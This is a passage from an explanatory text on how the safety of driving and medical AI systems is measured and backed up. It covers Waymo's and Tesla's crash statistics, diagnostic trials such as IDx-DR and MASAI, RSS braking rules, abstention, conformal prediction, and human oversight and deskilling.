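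### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

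Showing that a fleet is safer than people takes far longer. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would expect 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, while human drivers would expect 3.0, and nobody could tell those apart. The number of miles needed is approximately

$$n=\lambda_a\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_h-\lambda_a}\right)^2,$$

where λ_h is the human rate per mile and λ_a is the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a 20% improvement, the answer is 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for more common events:

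| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not test-drive enough miles before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

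Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The death rate in human driving has also risen. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts it at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, which lowers the requirement for a death-free fleet to about 250 million miles.

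Even so, Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. At the 2024 national rate, its mileage would result in about 3.3 deaths on average. A fleet with that rate would have one death or none about 16% of the time, so a record that good could easily be luck. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

### Injuries and airbags as stand-ins for deaths

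Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, which is why developers count them. They also count crashes in which an airbag deploys. To draw conclusions about deaths from these, a developer has to assume that the fleet's injury crashes are not much deadlier than other drivers' injury crashes:

$$\text{deaths per mile}=\text{injury crashes per mile}\times\text{deaths per injury crash}.$$

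If a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, its death rate is still lower unless its injury crashes are more than 5.6 times as deadly as theirs. That is a wide margin, but a new kind of failure could narrow it by making the fleet's crashes deadlier. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman about 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. A count of injury crashes would give that crash the same weight as one that caused only a sore neck.

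A developer can check the assumption by comparing crashes of different severity. If the fleet's advantage shrank as crashes got worse, deaths might not have fallen. In Waymo's data, the advantage grows from 82% for all injury crashes to 95% for those with a serious injury or death. This is reassuring, although the 95% is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which could lower the injury count even if they drive no more safely. Counting airbag crashes helps with this problem because airbags deploy whether or not the robotaxi is carrying anyone. Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for these crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference.

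Simulation gives some direct evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But the original crashes all involved human drivers, so reconstructing them can't reveal new mistakes the software might make.

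### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison covers its driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police records in the same areas. These are the rates per million miles, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
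| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals here are a simple calculation from the number of Waymo crashes, with the benchmark taken as exact. They cover only chance variation, not bias in the comparison.

Earlier peer-reviewed studies found similar reductions. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to the review of earlier work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The reduction has persisted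 as the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, so it is unlikely to be luck.

The reduction varies by crash type. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in many of them the robotaxi was probably the car in front. Separate research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

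### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees wrote the company's peer-reviewed comparisons, and Waymo has an interest in the result. But the crash counts come from reports that federal rules require Waymo to file, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a largely independent check. The researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. With that many crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

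The result depends on the researchers' judgement, since they classed only 22% of all reported crashes as ones people would report. Even if they had missed half of such crashes involving Waymo, the company's rate would still be about 36% below the human rate. Waymo supplied the mileage figures, so the study is not fully independent.

Another objection is that Waymo compares its cars with all drivers and not just careful ones. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A related concern is that Waymo's cars are newer than most, which a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

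The percentage reduction in crashes depends heavily on location. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is fairly similar across cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco is 90% in large part because the benchmark there is so high. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, it would be 73%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction in police-reportable crashes of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, though on few miles.

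Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This seems fair because busy districts have more crashes, but the company can't yet weight for time of day. Its comparison also excludes motorways and includes almost no driving in snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). These limits don't undermine the comparison for those roads, but they are a reason not to assume the same advantage elsewhere.

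Human drivers don't report every crash, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such adjustment.

Software changes are harder to deal with because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions, and the next update may behave differently. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would expect about three injury crashes a week at Waymo's current rate and 15 at the human rate, so an increase to the human rate would show up within a week or two. The same fleet would have one serious-injury crash every five months at Waymo's current rate. If an update tripled that rate, there would still be only one every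 seven or eight weeks, and the increase could take many months to notice. Waymo argues that splitting its record by version would leave too little data for each, and that its checks before release have to cover new versions.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts leave out harms such as blocking emergency vehicles and passing stopped school buses. It also argues that robotaxis add traffic. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, but this doesn't follow from an 82% lower crash rate. If passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, every extra robotaxi mile adds crash risk. If they would have driven, injury crashes fall unless the robotaxis cover more than 5.6 miles for each mile of driving they replace.

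### Why Tesla's figures answer a different question

Tesla publishes the average distance between crashes for customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This figure measures the software and an attentive driver together, so it can't show how often the software would crash without the driver.

Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 20,000 miles, and the driver catches 99% of these mistakes. The car will crash once every two million miles. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, but drivers relax and catch only 90% of them, the published figure will still be one crash every two million miles. IIHS warns that supervising is so monotonous that people's attention flags, and that many drivers trust such systems too much.

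The figure might still answer the narrower question of whether people crash less when they use the software. But drivers decide when to turn it on. If they use it mostly on easy roads and take over in heavy rain, the software will have a better record than ordinary driving even if it prevents no crashes. A fair comparison would need similar drivers on similar roads, with the same definition of a crash.

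Distance between crashes is also an awkward unit, because equal gains in distance can mean different reductions in crashes. In an example on Waymo's page, one system goes a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

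Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis could be compared directly with Waymo's, but IIHS reports that only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. Without mileage, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for every company that files federal crash reports. Two companies could have the same mix even if one company's cars crashed ten times as often per mile.

### IDx-DR and its preset thresholds

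IDx-DR, a real counterpart of the retinal network, decides on referrals without a clinician. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, published by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues in 2018, reports the study behind its American authorisation. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system.

The researchers set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance, which prevents a developer from deciding what counts as good enough after seeing the results. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and obtained complete results for 819, of whom 198 had disease that needed a specialist. The reference standard came from an independent reading centre that also had wider photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, so it could detect disease that IDx-DR's photographs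 didn't show.

Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both estimates were above their thresholds, as was the whole interval for specificity. True sensitivity, however, could still be a few points below its 85% threshold. With the same estimate, the researchers would have needed roughly 900 people with the disease, instead of 198, to raise the lower end of the interval to 85%.

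### MASAI and non-inferiority

The IDx-DR study compared the system's answers with a reference standard. A randomised trial can also show what happens to patients when clinicians use a system. The largest such trial in mammography is MASAI, which tested AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

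The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan but only advised them on whether the woman had cancer.

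The main aim was to establish non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check that its unfavourable end lies within the margin. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, because a study that is too small can miss a real one. In a trial with 1,000 women in each group, for example, researchers would expect about two interval cancers per group and could miss a doubling of the rate.

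Non-inferiority can also require less evidence than superiority. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below human drivers', Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 11 billion miles to show that the fleet is safer than they are, but 2.8 billion to show that it is no more than 20% worse.

MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screens. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Headlines described this as a 12% reduction. But with so few cancers, the true effect could be anything from about a 35% fall to a 19% rise (95% interval for the rate ratio, 0.65 to 1.19). The trial supports the conclusion that AI-supported screening isn't much worse on this measure, but doesn't show whether it is better. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and 21% fewer large tumours,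 but these percentages are based on even fewer cases.

The evidence that the AI group found more cancers is stronger. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that an earlier analysis found 29% more cancers detected at screening in the AI group. In the final results, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do with AI, according to the trial's interim results. For a health service short of radiologists, doing about as well with far fewer readings may matter more than detecting more cancers.

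Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it can rise even if interval cancers do not fall. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

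Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. Comparing the two groups at their next round of screening would help separate these explanations. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group at that round.

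## Fixed limits, abstention and human backup

A system with an excellent record can still make mistakes, so developers add safeguards. They may add a fixed rule that overrides the controller near a known danger, let the system pass difficult cases to a person, or have someone watch it and step in. A safeguard doesn't help if it fails when the system does. For example, a distance rule needs working sensors, and a supervising driver needs to be looking at the road.

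### A rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses five common-sense principles as mathematical rules, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind." A developer can add a check based on these rules that replaces a learned driving network's proposed action with braking if the car ahead is too close.

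The rule for what counts as too close assumes that the car in front brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up throughout its response time and then brakes more gently. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

where *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a*_acc is the most the rear car accelerates during that time, *a*_rear is the least it brakes afterwards, and *a*_front is the hardest the front car brakes. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

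Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes one second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second while responding, then covers another 60.5 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

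If the gap falls below that, the rear car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for one second. After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and the required braking always restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars heading towards each other.

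The proof holds only if its assumptions about braking are correct. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that started 56.5 metres behind and braked no harder than the rule requires could hit it at about 23 km/h. If the front car stops dead because it has hit a lorry, the safe gap is 81.5 metres. Assuming this about every car would prevent such crashes, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally. Under more optimistic assumptions, with a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s² by the rear car, the 56.5-metre gap falls to 22 metres. The researchers want regulators to set these values because the values determine how much risk the rule allows.

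A fixed rule doesn't inherit drivers' bad habits. A network that has learned to follow one second behind at 70 mph leaves a gap of about 31 metres, whereas the rule with the original numbers requires about 110. But a check that enforced this rule would brake almost constantly, so the developer would have to retrain the network to leave a larger gap or choose less cautious numbers for the rule.

### When the sensors miss the car

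The formula needs the other car's position and speed, which the perception software estimates. If the software fails to detect the car in front, the check has no gap to calculate and lets the controller accelerate. If the software detects the car but estimates its speed at 20 metres per second when it is actually 15, the check accepts a gap of 57 metres when the safe gap is about 67.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from planning errors and recommend at least two independent systems for detecting any object. If two systems each miss a car once in 10,000 times and their misses are independent, both miss the same car once in 100 million times. But if one in a hundred of each system's misses comes from something that makes both systems fail, such as thick fog, both miss the same car about once in a million times, or 100 times as often.

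Human backup can also fail in fog, because the driver may see no better than the cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation because of crashes in which Tesla's software failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). The agency has since escalated the investigation to a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

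A clinic can also use fixed rules, such as referring every patient who reports sudden loss of vision, regardless of the retinal network's output. That rule also depends on its inputs, so it doesn't help a patient whose symptom nobody recorded.

### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

Abstention means that a system gives no answer when it is too likely to be wrong. The retinal network could refer patients with high scores, clear those with low scores, and pass everyone in between to an ophthalmologist.

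Where to put the two cut-offs depends on what the different mistakes cost. Suppose that a missed case of disease costs 100 units, an unnecessary referral costs 5, and an ophthalmologist's reading costs 1. If the chance of disease is *p* and the ophthalmologist is always right, the expected costs are

$$\text{clear: }100p,\qquad \text{refer: }5(1-p),\qquad \text{ask the ophthalmologist: }1 .$$

Clearing the patient has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 1%, and referring has the lowest when *p* is above 80%. The ophthalmologist should read everything in between. If the ophthalmologist misses one case of disease in ten, the expected cost of a reading becomes 1 + 10*p*, and referring has the lowest expected cost whenever *p* is above 27%. The right cut-offs therefore depend on how good both the network and the backup are.

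They also depend on the network's scores being accurate probabilities. About 1% of patients with a score of 0.01 should have disease, and developers have to check this on cases with known answers. Abstention doesn't catch mistakes that the network makes confidently. If a network has learned to find collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, it may give an untreated collapse a very low score, and nobody will ask for a second opinion. Abstention also doesn't catch systematic errors that the network learned from its teachers.

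CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in 2023, learns from past cases when a diagnostic system should defer to clinicians. For each case it needs the system's score, the clinicians' decision and the true answer, but not the image. It finds the scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the system. On stored British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two radiologists, with the same share of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These results assume that clinicians would read the deferred cases as well as they did in the past, which a test on stored cases can't confirm.

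More recently, the MASAI trial tested a milder form of deferral on women being screened. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI system only selected which ones needed a second reader. The trial met its preset standard for interval cancers with far fewer readings.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a list of the answers it can't rule out. A developer who wants the list to contain the right answer 90% of the time could do the following:

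1. Take 99 cases that have known answers and played no part in training.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the network gave to the right answer from 1. The result is large when the network did badly.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, make the same calculation for every possible answer, and list those that don't exceed the threshold.

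If the list contains only "healthy" or only "disease", the clinic acts on that answer. If it contains both or neither, an ophthalmologist reads the photograph.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient resembles the other 99, the result for her true answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* past cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest result, and

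$$P(\text{the list contains the right answer})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

This still holds if the network is poor, but it will produce more lists with both answers, which means more work for the ophthalmologist.

The guarantee no longer holds when new patients' data differ from the earlier patients' data, for example because a clinic starts using an old camera that takes dim photographs. It is also hard to apply to driving, because successive video frames resemble each other and the car's own actions change what it encounters next.

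Even when the guarantee holds overall, single answers can be wrong more often than the permitted rate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients get a list with both answers. Those lists can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 600 patients who get a single answer, making 17% of the answers the clinic acts on wrong. The average can also hide missed disease. If 5% of patients have the disease, a system that listed only "healthy" for everyone would be right 95% of the time. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold using only patients with the disease, but they need enough of them. If the known answers came from clinicians, the guarantee covers agreement with those clinicians, including their mistakes.

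### Calling a person when two systems disagree

A second system can check one that gives no usable measure of uncertainty. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) train another network for the same task and call a person when the two systems' outputs differ by more than a set amount. The method needs only the first system's outputs, so it works on a product whose maker reveals nothing about its design.

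The researchers first tried this with two networks that identify objects in photographs. The main network's first answer was wrong for 25.2% of images. The two networks gave different first answers for 23.3% of images, and if a person labelled all of those correctly, the error rate fell to 10.7%. Sending the person the same number of randomly chosen images would have reduced it only to 19.3%. When an image counted as right if the correct answer was among the network's top five, the error rate fell from 8.0% to 2.8%.

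The remaining 10.7% are images on which both networks gave the same wrong answer, so the system didn't call on a person. This happened with about two-fifths of the main network's errors. People also make mistakes, and if they misjudged one in ten of the disputed images, the error rate would rise to about 13%.

For driving, the main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, and the second was a network trained on samples from 420 hours of driving with Autopilot in 16 Teslas. Disagreement between the two predicted 90.4% of the Autopilot disengagements that occurred in situations human reviewers had classed as difficult. The rate of false alarms also matters, because a more sensitive alarm catches more of the difficult moments, but drivers may start to ignore it.

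For this to work, the two systems need to make different mistakes. The photograph networks made different mistakes surprisingly often, even though they were trained on the same images. But if two retinal networks learned from graders who all overlook the same faint swelling, both would wrongly classify a patient with that swelling as healthy.

### Clinicians who follow wrong suggestions

All of these designs eventually rely on a person, who may accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, probably explains why the 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier did so badly when the suggestions were wrong.

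Suppose a network misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and a hospital expects its radiologists to catch 80% of those errors, which would let 10 through. If the radiologists caught errors at the rate of the very experienced group in that experiment (45.5%), 27 would get through. At the inexperienced group's rate (19.8%), 40 would get through. The experiment was artificial, but a hospital still shouldn't assume that a radiologist who reads well alone will catch the network's mistakes equally well.

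One way to keep radiologists from copying the network's answer is to have them record their own before they see it. This keeps the two opinions independent but gives up some of the time the network was supposed to save. Abstention has an advantage over showing suggestions for every case, because a clinician who receives a deferred case with no suggested answer has nothing to copy.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

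Human backup also depends on people keeping the skill they had before the system arrived. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether AI was used. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients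 before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

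The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. That pattern would also appear if some centres' rates had been high by chance in the three months beforehand. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for preventing cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

*Augmentation or erosion?* identified this as the only study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance fell after they had used AI. A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

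| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high after AI as before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

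The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone. They also cite research in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance when they used such software, which would fit a change in how doctors search for growths rather than forgotten knowledge. But the Norwegian trial didn't count growths under 5 millimetres, so if the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, the trial wouldn't have detected the same problem.

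The Polish arrangement is probably more realistic for a hospital, because a clinician who handles the cases a system passes to her still works beside that system every day. If her unaided reading gets worse, cut-offs based on her earlier performance will send her cases that the system should have decided or that need a second person.

### Taking over a Level 2 car

Unlike a driver, a clinician can usually take another minute over a difficult scan. In simulator experiments, drivers commonly need two or three seconds to take back control after an alarm, and longer if they were looking at something else. They may also take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation.

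Suppose a car doing 70 mph is 110 metres from a stationary vehicle when its driver needs to act. A driver who starts braking after 1.15 seconds, the delay in Regulation 157's simpler model, travels 36 metres first. With full braking at 7.6 m/s², the car stops about 10 metres short of the vehicle (ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force). A driver who takes three seconds to start braking travels 94 metres first and hits the vehicle at about 60 mph.

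Level 2 driving software can make a mistake without detecting it, so the driver may get no alarm. Tesla says its systems need "fully attentive" drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The requirement gets harder to meet as the software improves. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 20,000 miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year has to catch one about every 18 months, after hundreds of hours in which watching the road made no difference.

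Drivers supervising self-driving software don't always prevent its mistakes. AP reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the company's self-driving software. Some of the incidents led to crashes and injuries. The count doesn't show how often supervision fails, because nobody reports the mistakes that drivers corrected in time.

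### A fatal override in Texas

A person who takes over can also make things worse. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, and it went straight through a junction where it should have turned right.

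The report doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out. If that is true, he didn't decide to override the software. Cars let the pedal override the software because the driver may have information that the software lacks, but the pedal has the same effect when the driver's foot has slipped or gone limp.

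Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) describes Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature Tesla is adding that lets the software intervene while a person is driving manually. A limit on human overrides might have prevented a crash like the one in Katy. But it again depends on accurate perception, because a car that wrongly detects an obstacle could stop its driver from accelerating to get clear of a railway crossing.

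One crash doesn't show how often overrides do harm, but some arithmetic shows how careful the person has to be. Suppose a diagnostic system is wrong in 5% of cases. A clinician corrects 60% of those errors but also changes 4% of the right answers to wrong ones. The final error rate is

$$0.05\times0.4+0.95\times0.04=5.8\%,$$

which is worse than the system alone. To do any good, the clinician must spoil fewer than about 3.2% of the right answers. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, the limit drops to 0.6%. So the better the system gets, the more selective a person has to be about overruling it. (If some errors are much worse than others, an override that prevents one serious error may be worth several minor ones.)

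### Where human backup works

It still makes sense to keep people involved, because they can use information that the system never receives. An ophthalmologist may know that a patient's sight became blurred last week, and a driver may hear a police officer shouting directions. People can also notice when a system keeps making the same mistake and get it switched off. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that a biased system could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised".

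People and software can also do better together than people do alone. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that difference could exist because using AI makes doctors worse at working unaided. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without more detail about each trial, such as whether the doctors in the unaided group had used AI before.

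The driving evidence is weaker. According to Teslarati, Tesla's figures show 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that set off airbags when drivers supervise Full Self-Driving, compared with about 2.1 million when they drive Teslas manually with features such as automatic emergency braking. Easier roads could explain some of the gap, but nothing in the figures suggests that supervised driving is worse overall than manual driving.

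Human backup is most likely to help when the person has time to think, has their own information, and forms an opinion before seeing the system's answer. An ophthalmologist who reads the photographs that the retinal network couldn't classify confidently can meet all three conditions. A Level 2 driver has the information but often only a second or two to use it.

A hospital can also test whether its human backup works. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images their staff check, to see how many the staff catch. A hospital could similarly give radiologists old scans with known diagnoses, add a wrong suggestion to some of them, and tell the radiologists afterwards. Carmakers would have to run such tests on a track or in a simulator, because it would be unsafe to make a car swerve on a public road to test its driver.

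## Safety cases and the approval of driving systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It brings together simulations, crash records and human backup, none of which is enough on its own to show that a driving system is ready for release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with setting a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

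### A short safety case for a cloned driver

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on 200 miles of city streets, using a network trained by behavioural cloning. A much-shortened safety case might look like this:

1. **Claim.** The cars will have fewer than half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers on the same streets.
2. **Limits of use.** They will drive only on mapped streets with limits up to 30 mph, in daylight, without snow or fog. Outside those limits, they will pull over and stop.
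3. **Training data.** Trained drivers recorded 50,000 hours on these streets. Reviewers removed speeding and rolling stops, and the company added recovery data with DAgger.
4. **Tests.** The network passed 5,000 closed-loop scenarios and a set of emergency stops on a track. It also drove a million miles on the road with safety drivers and had no injury crashes.
5. **After release.** The company will investigate every crash and withdraw the cars if injuries exceed a preset rate.

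AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, helps developers build the part of the safety argument that concerns the network. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and a written argument that it is sufficient. The people who train the network have no access to the data used for its final verification, so they can't tune the network to pass.

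The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Recordings from rural motorways would be irrelevant to the robotaxis. The data would be incomplete without views from positions the car reaches through its own mistakes, and unbalanced if they contained only three school buses. Accuracy is harder to apply to imitation. A reviewer can check the label "pedestrian" by looking at the picture, but an accurate recording of a driver rolling through a stop sign still teaches the network to do the same. The company therefore has to check its drivers' behaviour against a standard outside the recordings, such as the traffic code.

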